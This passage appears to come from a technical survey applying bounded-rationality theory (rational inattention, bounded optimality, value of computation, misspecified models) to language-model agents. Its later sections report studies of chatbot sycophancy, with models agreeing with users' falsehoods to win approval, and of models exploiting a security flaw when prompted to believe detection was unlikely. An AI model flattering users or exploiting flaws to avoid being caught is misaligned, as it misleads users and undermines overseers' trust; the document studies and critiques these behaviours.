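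The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these same decisions. On some tasks, some models also deferred in almost every case, so always predicting "defer" would have done well there too.

A harder test of the fitted costs is whether they predict the effect of a change. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the correlation between the predicted and actual improvement in their decisions was 0.56. When they gave the models the correct probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26, so the fitted costs did not predict the improvement. Having a probability in the prompt made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The prompt was meant to change only the models' beliefs, but it also changed the preferences that their decisions implied, so costs fitted under one prompt may not hold under another.

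### Whether transformer attention is rational inattention

Some researchers argue that language models are rationally inattentive by design. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a mechanism called *attention* that decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. It gives each earlier token a relevance score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

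αᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) draws an analogy with people who save effort by ignoring less relevant details. Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, go further and show that these weights solve an optimisation problem similar to the inattentive agent's:

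maximise Σ αᵢsᵢ − τ Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ

The mathematics is correct, but every softmax solves a problem of this form. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) derives attention from a maximum-entropy problem without mentioning costly information. The second term here is the entropy of the weights, which rewards spreading them out. It contains no probabilities of states, so it can't measure how much the agent has learned about the world.

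Attention also has no default habits p(a), so its formula matches the inattentive agent's only if those habits are fixed and equal. The most distinctive predictions of rational inattention are that the agent stops looking when one state is common enough and treats duplicates as a single option, but both depend on habits that adjust. If a prompt contains two tokens with identical scores, attention gives each a full share, as softmax does with duplicate buttons. The network also computes every score, so a low weight saves no computation.

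A language-model agent may still behave as though it were rationally inattentive, for example by reading fewer files when little is at stake. Only tests of its behaviour, like the matching task, can show whether it does.

### Testing a fitted model on held-out menus

A good fit to past choices does not show that the agent calculates anything like the formula, or that the fitted goal is its real one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that very different goals can fit the same behaviour. Researchers can also mistake their own ignorance for randomness in the agent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a softmax model to choices made at temperature zero, where the language model hardly varies its answers, so the noise in the fit represents whatever the researchers left out of their description of the options. They also fitted the model to all their data and kept none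 for testing, because they aimed to explain the choices, not predict them.

If the aim is prediction, the developer has to test the fitted model on choices that were not used to fit it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices that six small language models made between lotteries, then used them to predict the models' choices between new lotteries. The best function for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted 94 per cent of its choices correctly, but the best function for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 predicted only 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They warn that many studies interpret a fitted utility function without first checking that it predicts well.

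For the cleanup agent, a test could go as follows:

1. Build menus that vary the stakes, the share of folders that are links, the number of options and the number of duplicates. Shuffle the order and run each menu many times.
2. Set aside whole menus. If some answers to a menu are in the fitting data and others in the test data, even a model that has only memorised the menus will look accurate.
3. Set aside one kind of change as well. For example, fit the models to menus on which links and copies are equally common, and test them on menus with 80/20 odds.
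4. Fit each model to the remaining menus, and score its predictions by the average of −ln P(the option the agent chose). Lower is better.
5. Compare the scores with two reference points: a rule that always predicts the agent's overall choice frequencies, and the best score possible given how much the agent varies when it repeats the same menu.

The second reference point is needed because even the true model cannot reliably predict a random choice. If an agent chooses randomly, with a 73 per cent chance of being right each time, no model can expect to predict more than 73 per cent of its choices, and the best possible expected score is 0.58.

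In the matching task, a held-out change in the odds can clearly separate the models. Suppose softmax and rational inattention both fit an agent's choices at equal odds, and the developer then tests them at 80/20. Rational inattention needs a small allowance for slips, say 1 per cent, because a single choice to which it gave zero probability would make its score infinite. If the agent now always presses the common button, rational inattention scores 0.01 and softmax 0.51, where lower is better. If the agent is still right 73 per cent of the time in each state, softmax scores 0.58 and rational inattention 1.67.

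## Accounting for limits on computation and memory

Rational inattention models penalize an agent for acquiring information about the world but not for computing with it. A coding agent that has already read every relevant file may still need many tokens to work out what its own script will do to them. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have each developed an account of good choice that includes this computation.

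### Satisficing and the aspiration level

An agent that satisfices, in Simon's sense, needs a standard for what counts as good enough. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, call this an aspiration level. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone offered seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so this person may take it without looking at the remaining five.

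The best aspiration level depends on how much it costs to keep looking. Suppose each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and examining one costs c. An agent that already has an option worth x will find a better one with probability (10 − x)/10, and the average improvement is then (10 − x)/2. It should stop when the expected gain no longer exceeds the cost:

(10 − x)²/20 = c

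The agent should accept anything worth at least 8 if c is 0.2, and anything worth at least 6 if c is 0.8. In this setting, satisficing with the right aspiration level is optimal.

To find out whether the agents that paid the first business to make an offer were satisficing, a tester could make that offer gradually worse. An agent with an aspiration level will eventually refuse, while one that takes whatever arrives first will not.

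### Bounded optimality

A perfect chess player would always make the move with the best expected result. No program on an ordinary computer can do this under tournament rules, because a program that searched every line to the end would run out of time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore compare whole programs instead of single moves. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well as any other that its machine could run:

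l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

V is the average utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. Only finitely many programs fit in M's memory, so at least one must achieve the highest V. Russell and Subramanian object that satisficing adjusts the aspiration level but leaves the rest of the agent's design fixed.

One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a mail-sorting machine that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules for reading addresses, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. If no rule has finished when that letter arrives, the machine earns nothing. The times and rewards below are theirs, and the averages are calculated from them.

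| Rule | Time needed | Reward if it finishes | Average reward | Average on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The medium rule is best on the original machine and the slow rule on the faster one. Running several rules in turn does no better on either machine. If the machine always had the full ten seconds, it should use the slow rule even at the original speed.

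Because this standard applies to programs, a bounded-optimal agent can still take a bad action. If links are rare enough, the best program will skip the check and occasionally delete a live project. Nobody knows how to find the best program for a language-model agent, so such an agent can't be certified as bounded-optimal. Showing that an agent falls short is easier, because that only requires finding another program that does better with the same resources.

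### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths turn bounded optimality into a method for explaining human thinking. They look for the mental procedure, or heuristic, h that maximises:

E[utility of the result | h] − E[cost of the time and mental resources h uses]

Effort spent on one decision is not available for the next. To account for this, a researcher first states the problem the mind has to solve, then assumes which operations the mind can perform and how much effort each one takes. The researcher derives the best procedure from this and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

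Lieder and Griffiths offer resource-rational analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Being able to revise the assumptions is useful, but a researcher who can keep changing the assumed demands on time and computation can make almost any behaviour look efficient. With an AI agent, a developer can measure tokens, tool calls and seconds directly and keep those figures fixed. The agent may still have no reason to use less of these resources, depending on its training and instructions.

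### Simple rules in uncertain settings

Simon's work also inspired the theory of *ecological rationality*, which holds that people use simple rules suited to their environment. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, notes that such rules often perform well in the environments they are adapted to, and that satisficing may be fast, frugal and resilient to shocks. Some defenders go further and argue that when probabilities are uncertain, a simple rule can do better than trying to optimise, even if thinking took no time or effort.

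The cleanup example shows how this can happen. Suppose one folder in a hundred is a link, and an agent estimates this rate from the 20 folders it has seen. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of them was a link. In that case, the agent estimates the rate at zero and deletes, which averages −0.1. If it has seen a link, it inspects, which averages 7.9. Overall, it averages about 1.4, while an agent that always inspects averages 7.9 without estimating anything.

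The simple rule does better here because the optimising agent treats a rough estimate as exact. A more careful optimiser would allow for rates it had not yet observed, and would inspect too. If only one folder in 10,000 were a link, always inspecting would score about 1.9 points less per folder than always deleting. The rule's advantage therefore depends on the environment, as ecological rationality implies.

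### The value of a computation

An agent also has to decide when to stop thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of a computation* as how much the decision is expected to improve if the agent performs that computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. The agent should act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

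Suppose an agent's best option is worth 10 for certain, and it estimates a rival at 9 with a standard deviation of 2. It could work out the rival's exact value by thinking. If the answer is below 10, the agent keeps its first choice and has gained nothing. If the answer is above 10, it switches and gains the difference. For a normal distribution, the average gain is:

σ × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))], where d = (10 − 9)/σ = 0.5

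Here σ is the standard deviation, φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and 1 − Φ(d) is the chance of a result above d. This gives 2 × (0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309), or about 0.40. The rival turns out better 31 per cent of the time, and in those cases it is better by 1.28 on average. The agent should therefore think only if thinking uses up less than 0.40 in value. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, thinking would be worth only 0.08, because the answer would seldom change the choice.

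Most computations give only part of the answer. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that an ideal agent's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. If each computation costs 0.05, the agent in this example should perform no more than eight on average. It may perform more in a particular case if the results keep conflicting.

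A simple shortcut is to ask whether one more computation would gain more points than are deducted for it if the agent had to act straight afterwards. Hay and colleagues show that this rule tends to stop too early. Suppose the rival is worth 14 if two independent facts both hold and 4 otherwise, and each fact has an even chance of holding. Confirming one fact raises the rival's expected value only from 6.5 to 9, which is still below the other option's 10, so an agent using the shortcut never starts checking. Checking the first fact, and then the second if the first holds, would gain 1 point on average. If each check deducts 0.2 points, the average deduction would be 0.3, so the agent loses 0.7 by using the shortcut.

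### Deciding how long to think

Calculating that thinking is worth 0.40 also takes thought. If the thinking takes away 0.35 and the calculation takes away 0.1, an agent that does both loses 0.45 to gain 0.40. To avoid this, it would have to decide whether the calculation was worthwhile, which takes more thought, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian propose that the designer choose the agent's program in advance, so that the agent computes for a reasonable time without having to justify each step. Lieder and Griffiths argue similarly that, for people, evolution and learning have already done most of the search for good procedures. They add that people may need rough rules for choosing among these procedures.

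Another reply is that an agent can control its own reasoning to some extent without doing so perfectly. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that perfect control can do worse than none because it uses so much computation, but that some control can do better than either.

A language model can learn from training how long to reason, so the designer doesn't have to decide this. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely and deducts a fixed amount for every token. Models trained this way reason briefly on easy problems and longer on hard ones. This avoids the regress, but the habits that worked in training may not suit later tasks.

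### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

An agent that has just written a deletion script may be unsure whether the script follows junctions. If it knows how every function in the script behaves, it can find out by tracing what the script will do, which takes time but no new observation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about the state of the world.

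Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. One could apply the rule only after the reasoner has proved the implication. But as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, the reasoner might then assign arbitrary probabilities until it finishes the calculation, when it no longer needs them. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) instead adds states that contradict mathematics, so that an agent can give some probability to a program behaving in a way it never could.

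Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the reasoner always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader could sell it one share for each digit and pay out on only about one in ten. The trader would make 20 cents a share on average, so the total profit would grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices prevent any trading strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, fairly quickly) from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its price for late digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before it can calculate them.

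Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard, but they call it "ultimately impractical". It uses computation inefficiently, has no method for choosing what to reason about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Still, it offers a definition of reasonable belief for an agent that has not finished calculating. A developer can use part of that definition to test a coding agent. The developer asks the agent for the probability that each of many programs will produce a certain output, runs the programs, and checks whether about one in ten of the outputs rated at 10 per cent occur.

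### Whether extra reasoning tokens are worthwhile

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) tested whether language models adapt their reasoning to the problem. They generated 3,000 puzzles, each with 3 to 16 variables and a series of trials. They gave the model the logical rule, such as AND, and asked it to find which pair of variables produced the output. The model could test the pairs one at a time, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that didn't fit.

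Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were more. The shift was weaker or absent when the rule was XOR (exactly one of the two variables is on) or its opposite, XNOR. DeepSeek's reasoning model was almost always right, while its standard model, DeepSeek V3, did worse on XOR and XNOR as the number of variables grew. When V3 was told to answer without reasoning, its accuracy soon approached chance or zero. The reasoning grew steadily longer as the puzzles got larger.

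Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation, but the evidence for this is weak. The best statistical model of when the language models used elimination had a pseudo-R² of only 0.160, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Another language model classified the strategies and was right on 86 per cent of a hand-labelled sample.

The proposed explanation for XOR, that its trials rule out fewer pairs and so make elimination less useful, is also doubtful. If the variables are independent and evenly split between on and off, an average trial rules out half of the unrelated wrong pairs under XOR but only three-eighths under AND. AND has an advantage only if the model starts with the rare trials where the output is on.

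The experiment also included no penalty for using tokens and no calculation of how much reasoning would have been best. A model might write more on harder puzzles and still write far too much on all of them. Hu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may reflect difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results. A better test would make tokens scarce, so that using them on one problem leaves fewer for another.

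### Sharing a budget across problems

In August 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues ran such a test in *R³-Bench*. They gave models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with one budget for all six. The budget was 20 or 80 per cent of what the model normally used on a contest. They measured it in output tokens when the model worked without tools, and in tool actions when it worked as an agent.

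They also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several budget levels. They used the success rates to calculate how to divide the contest budget to get the most correct answers. The table compares this reference with the models' own results on programming problems.

| Model and setting | 20% budget: contest | 20% budget: reference | 80% budget: contest | 80% budget: reference |
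|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 0.68 | 1.28 | 2.60 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.5, agent | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 0.60 | 1.88 | 2.68 | 3.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, agent | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no tools | 1.38 | 3.12 | 3.06 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agent | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |

Across six models and all three subjects, the reference did better in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. It has a large advantage because it uses advance information about how much effort each problem needs. Its budget levels are also the ones that did best in only five runs, some of which were lucky. The gap is therefore partly due to missing information and chance, as well as poor allocation.

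Splitting the budget equally requires no such knowledge. With an 80 per cent budget and no tools, an equal split beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but four according to its results section. This comparison also favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

The effect of problem order is clearer evidence of poor allocation. Without tools, all six models did worse on the last problem than on the first at both budget levels, although the order was random. With a 20 per cent budget, the first problem took between 21 and 53 per cent of the output, so the models seem to have spent their tokens on whichever problems came first.

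Wang and colleagues also gave three of the models a simple rule for working as agents with a 20 per cent budget: try every problem once before using more of the budget on any of them. On programming, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10, GLM-5.2 from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3 from 1.00 to 1.56. Without the rule, these agents were not bounded-optimal on programming, since the same models did better with the same budget when they followed it. But on abstract reasoning, the rule lowered Hy-3 from 1.22 to 0.48.

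More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps. But the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, date from April and May 2026, and the range of capability was narrow. The results don't show how well later models divide a budget.

### Agents that plan their own effort

In *Thinking Before Thinking* (September 2026), Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta compared two agent designs with the same workers and the same limit on model calls. One had an explicit stage for planning effort, in which a controller reviewed progress, proposed next steps, weighed them against the remaining budget and assigned the work. In the other, the agent chose each step in a single call. Calls spent on planning counted towards the limit.

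With the largest budgets, the planning agents scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. When GPT-5.5 had to rebuild computer programs from their documentation, planning raised its score from 63.7 to 71.5 per cent. With small budgets, planning could lower scores because it leaves fewer calls for the work itself, which is a practical form of the regress. On the program-rebuilding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 limited to 400 calls scored 56.6 per cent with planning and 62.7 per cent without it. When allowed 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2 per cent with planning and 65.3 per cent without it.

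Planning may not explain the whole gain. Without planning, GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18 per cent of its 1,200 calls, so the planning agent also did much more work. The planning controller also worked from a short summary and looked up earlier results when needed, while the other agent carried its full history, which sometimes exceeded a million characters. Dahal and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

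### Limited memory as a source of false beliefs

An agent can also make a poor choice because it has lost information it once had. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that reasons correctly from a faulty memory. At every step, some of its stored observations may change or disappear, and it recomputes its belief from what remains. Its belief can therefore shift even when it observes nothing new. It then chooses an action by softmax over values learned for an agent with that memory.

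Their test is a T-shaped maze. The agent has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to the matching object at one end of the top corridor. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a chance θ of being erased. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of θ:

- At θ = 0, the agent looks once and goes straight to the right end.
- At θ = 0.4, it stays to collect several sightings before it leaves.
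- At θ = 0.7, it forgets on the way and goes back to check.
- At θ = 1, it doesn't bother to look and guesses.

The extra looks at θ = 0.4 make sense because the agent still remembers a single sighting after three steps only 22 per cent of the time. If it has made three sightings, three, four and five steps ago, the chance that it remembers at least one is 37 per cent. An observer who assumed the agent had perfect memory would think the extra looks were a waste of time.

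Zhu and colleagues also infer θ from behaviour. Their method, a nested particle filter, starts with many candidate values of θ and simulates many possible memories for each. After every action, it calculates how likely each simulated agent was to take that action, and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted it well. After 100 steps the average error in θ was 0.0087, and most of the improvement came within the first 20 to 30 steps. In one run the method did not at first clearly separate 0.4 from 0.6, because the two values produce similar behaviour, but it later settled on the correct value, 0.4.

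Zhu and colleagues built the model to describe people, so that an AI assistant could detect when a user needs a reminder. They tested it only on simulated users whose forgetting exactly matched the method's assumptions. Using the method also requires knowing how the environment works, what the user has observed and what the user wants.

To use this approach on an AI agent, a developer would need a model of forgetting in which many facts can be lost together rather than independently. Coding agents often replace the older part of a long session with a summary, which can drop many facts at once. The developer would also need to know how the agent behaves at each level of memory. Training a separate policy for each level is impractical for a large model, but the developer could run the same model with different parts of its history removed. The maze agents had learned to allow for their own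 forgetting, whereas a language model may not go back and check for missing facts if nothing in its context indicates that the summary left them out.

An AI agent is easier to study than a person in one respect, because the developer can often read exactly what was in its context when it acted. Suppose a coding agent lists the junctions in a folder early in a session, a later summary omits them, and the agent then deletes the folder. The developer can restore the missing line and rerun the decision several times. If the agent now inspects the folder instead of deleting it, the missing line explains the deletion. Otherwise, the developer should examine how the agent used the information.

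## Diagnosing a wrong world-model

An agent can have every relevant fact in its context and still hold a false belief because its world-model is wrong. The agent may just lack data. For example, one that has never seen a script follow a junction might need only a few examples to correct its model. Or the model may be *misspecified*, meaning that none of the hypotheses the agent can consider is true. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes people in this position as learning from data but excluding the process that produced it. More data then leads them only to the least inaccurate of their wrong hypotheses.

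### An agent that settles on the worse tool

Suppose a coding agent can use either tool A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, or tool B, which succeeds 80 per cent. It estimates the rates from experience, but in its model B's rate is always ten percentage points lower than A's.

| Tools the agent uses | Success it observes | Rates it infers | Tool it then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 60% | A 60%, B 50% | A |
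| Only B | 80% | A 90%, B 80% | A |
| Both equally often | A 60%, B 80% | A 74%, B 64% | A |

The agent settles on A permanently and loses 20 successes per hundred uses. Trying B does not correct this, because B's good results also raise the agent's estimate of A.

This is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define by two conditions. The agent's behaviour must be the best available given its belief. The belief must also fit the data that this behaviour produces at least as well as any other the agent can entertain. They measure the misfit of a hypothesis θ by:

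K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × Σ Q(y | x) ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

Here σ(x) is how often the agent takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability according to θ. The belief may include only hypotheses with the smallest K. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learning agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind.

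σ(x) weights the misfit, so actions the agent never takes do not count. K is zero for the agent that uses only A, because it expects 60 per cent and gets 60 per cent. Its log would show perfectly calibrated predictions. Asking the agent whether its model might be wrong may not help either. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that in this theory only the outside analyst considers that possibility.

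An agent that merely lacks data can look the same. Suppose another agent can learn the two rates separately but starts with a guess of 50 per cent for B. It also stays with A and predicts accurately, but a few dozen trials of B would correct it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that many false beliefs can survive this way. In one example, the average outcome of action x is 10 + 10x, and the agent's best action equals the slope it believes in. If it believes the average outcome is 35 + 5x, it chooses x = 5 and gets the average of 60 it expected, so it has no reason to try x = 10, the best action under the true slope.

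With a misspecified model, an agent can keep a false belief even when it keeps trying every action. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises above-average performances and criticises below-average ones. Each performance is independent of the last, so the next one is on average 0.8 standard deviations better after criticism and 0.8 worse after praise. An instructor whose model leaves out this return to the average concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it.

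A misspecified model can also be harmless. For example, a worker might face a tax whose rate rises with income, but think of it as a fixed sum plus a constant rate. The worker fits a straight line to the tax owed around their current income. The line's slope matches the true tax rate on the next pound earned, so the worker puts in exactly the right amount of effort. A worker who instead confuses the average rate with the rate on the next pound works too much.

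### Sycophancy as a wrong model of approval

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, a chatbot wants approval and can either agree with a false claim or correct it. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The chatbot's world-model has only one number, θ. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction with probability 1 − θ, so it can't conceive of users who like both or neither. If it agrees in a share π of its replies, the best-fitting value is:

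θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

The chatbot prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 80 per cent of corrections. A chatbot that always agrees gets 60 per cent approval, infers that corrections would get 40 per cent, and goes on agreeing. One that always corrects gets 80 per cent approval, infers that agreement would get 20 per cent, and goes on correcting. Unlike the agent with two tools, this chatbot can switch from agreeing to correcting, but only if corrections make up more than a quarter of its experience.

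| Approval of agreement | Approval of correction | Chatbot with the one-number model | Chatbot that can learn both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Corrects | Corrects |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Settles on either, depending on its history | Does what users approve of more |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches back and forth | Does what users approve of more |

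Xu, Qu and colleagues conclude that honesty is secure only in a bounded region of rewards (the second row), so rewarding honesty more than sycophancy is not enough. The conclusion follows from their assumptions, but the boundary is at 50 per cent only because they made the two probabilities add up to 1. If the chatbot assumed that they added up to 1.2, the boundary would be at 60 per cent. The theory also gives no evidence that language models cannot learn the two rates separately.

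The experiment tested the predictions on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. In each round, a simulated user stated a falsehood, and the model chose to agree or correct it and received a score of 0 or 1. The experiment covered 100 combinations of the probabilities that agreement (p_S) and correction (p_H) would be rewarded, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each combination. The prompt contained the last ten rounds and an instruction to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". By the end, the models almost never agreed when only correction was usually rewarded, and nearly always agreed when only agreement was usually rewarded. Results varied widely when both rewards were likely. The models switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both rewards were unlikely.

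This matches the theory, but models with no false beliefs could produce much the same pattern. Where both rewards are likely, agreement earns more in some settings and correction earns more in others. A model that learned both rates perfectly would therefore agree in some settings and correct in others, so its results would also vary widely. Frequent switching could come from a habit of repeating whatever was rewarded and changing after a failure. If both replies succeed 30 per cent of the time, that habit produces a switch in 70 per cent of rounds. A sharper test would use only settings with reward rates such as 60 and 80 per cent, start some runs with a history of agreement and others with a history of correction, and check whether the two groups continue to behave differently.

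In a second experiment, the models could exploit a security flaw, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if caught, or report it for a guaranteed 10 points. Exploiting the flaw scores more on average only if the chance of being caught is below 45 per cent. Xu, Qu and colleagues set the models' beliefs through the prompt. Models told that the risk was under 10 per cent, and that they should rarely update this belief "even after failures", exploited the flaw almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. Models told that the risk was above 90 per cent almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. These results mainly show that the models followed instructions. The pessimistic prompt also described safety as the model's "highest priority", so it may have changed the model's goal as well as its belief.

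Neither experiment involved training a model, so the results show how some models respond to ten rounds of feedback but provide little evidence about how sycophancy arises in training. Xu, Qu and colleagues argue that learning from a prompt resembles Bayesian updating, but training adjusts a model's weights over many examples and need not involve fitting a theory of what users like. To test how sycophancy arises in training, researchers could fine-tune copies of one model at approval rates of 60 and 80 per cent, starting some copies with a habit of agreeing, and check which copies remain sycophantic without any instruction to seek approval.

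Xu, Qu and colleagues propose shaping an agent's beliefs instead of its rewards. Developers could add a separate component whose risk estimates can't fall below a set minimum, include more examples of failure and caution in the training data, or disable the parts of a network that represent low risk. Xu, Qu and colleagues have not tried any of these. A minimum risk estimate protects only at the stakes it was designed for. In the security game, a minimum of 50 per cent deters the agent when success pays 100 points, but if success paid 1,000, the agent would exploit the flaw at any risk below 90 per cent. And when the real risk is zero, the cautious agent gives up 90 points each time.

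### Agents smaller than their world

Better design cannot remove every misspecification. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why, using the example of an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. A complete model of that world would have to include the agent itself. The agent's model of itself would be as large as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

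Bayesian theory often assumes *realizability*, which means that the agent gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability from the start. Even without this assumption, the agent predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. For example, if it initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, its total prediction error will exceed that hypothesis's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, where the error on each observation is −ln of the probability given to it beforehand.

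Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent's probabilities may still not match actual frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, it may mistake what causes what, and its beliefs may swing for ever. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but can only believe that it lands heads 40 or 60 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of 60 per cent by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over enough flips, heads will at some point lead by enough to make the agent nearly certain of 60 per cent, and later tails will lead by enough to make it nearly certain of 40, and so on without end. An agent can also predict well and still act badly, like the one that accurately predicts tool A's results.

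Demski and Garrabrant note, however, that an agent might hold a short, true description of the world, such as its physical laws and starting conditions, but be unable to work out most of what follows. Its problem would be the logical uncertainty described in the previous section. A particular decision also seldom requires a model of the whole world. A coding agent is easily large enough to represent the hypothesis that a folder is a link, so its size does not explain why it would overlook that possibility.

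In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it counts as true if the set contains the real one. For instance, "B succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time" leaves A and the rest of the world unspecified. The agent values each policy by its worst expected result within the set. If it can learn which of its hypotheses are true, it can eventually do about as well as the best guarantee any of them offers, which in this example is a 75 per cent success rate. But that guarantee may be far below what is possible, and there is none if the real distribution is outside every set. The theory is mostly mathematics so far, with no established way to build a large language-model agent on it.

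### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even an agent whose estimates are right on average will tend to overrate the option it chooses. Suppose it compares ten options whose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and its estimates contain independent errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent's estimate of the option it chooses will average 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2.

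True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of the winner's estimate is error, and its true value is about 1.1. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this overestimation the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. With 1,000 options, the winner's estimate is about 4.6 and its true value is about 2.3. Searching more widely still finds better options, but the gap between estimate and true value also grows.

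An agent that knows how large its errors are can correct for this by shrinking each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = estimate × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Shrinking an agent's estimates toward a shared prior mean changes what it expects, but can change its choice only when the errors differ in size. For example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option with an estimate of 3 and an error of standard deviation 2 shrinks to 0.6, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks to 1.2 and becomes the better choice.

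### Plans that exploit a learned simulator

A planner that tries thousands of action sequences in a learned simulator faces a worse version of this problem. The simulator's errors are often largest for actions unlike those in its training data, which the planner is free to try, so they aren't independent noise of a known size. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planning of this kind pushes a simulator into situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Small errors also build up with each simulated step. More searching can therefore make the chosen plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) cites an earlier case in which the real return fell as planning continued, while the predicted return stayed high. In its own tests on published world-models, two common planning methods could end in such plans, and the world-models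 couldn't detect them.

The problem is hard to rule out in principle. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world-model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough range of policies, unless the world-model ranks them all correctly or rates them all the same. The theorem does not show that a planner will find the misranked policies, or that they will do much harm. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of safety holds.

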